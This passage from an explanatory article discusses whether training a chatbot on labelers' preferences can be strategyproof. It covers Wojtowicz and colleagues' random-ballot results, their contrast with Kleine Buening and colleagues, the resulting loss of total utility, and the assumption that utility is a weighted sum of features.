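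Random ballots are a special case, in which the chatbot answers each question as a randomly chosen labeler would. The company doesn't need a separate chatbot for each labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model that answers partly at random can match the average result for everyone, or come as close to it as we like.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary training can be strategyproof. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and the training questions are as varied as the ones the chatbot will face, the trained model has the same average effects as following a randomly chosen labeler on each question. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' result because the two chatbots choose answers differently. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, the chatbot always gives the answer with the highest estimated value, so a small lie can change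 its answer completely. Wojtowicz and colleagues' chatbot gives each answer with a probability that depends on its estimated value.

Encouraging honest reports can again reduce total utility. If a few people have a lot at stake and most people mildly prefer the opposite, random ballots usually follow the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how far the resulting total utility can fall below the best possible. The loss was limited in their four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were worse off than if the chatbot had chosen its answers at random.

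Both methods assume that we can describe every answer with the same list of features and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The labelers don't have to agree about why a feature matters. Ana could give "leaves the pool undisturbed" a high weight because of the spirit, while Ben gave it a low one. But if the list left out whatever she took to be a sign of the spirit's mood, the method's protection for honest reporting would cover only a simplified version of her preferences.
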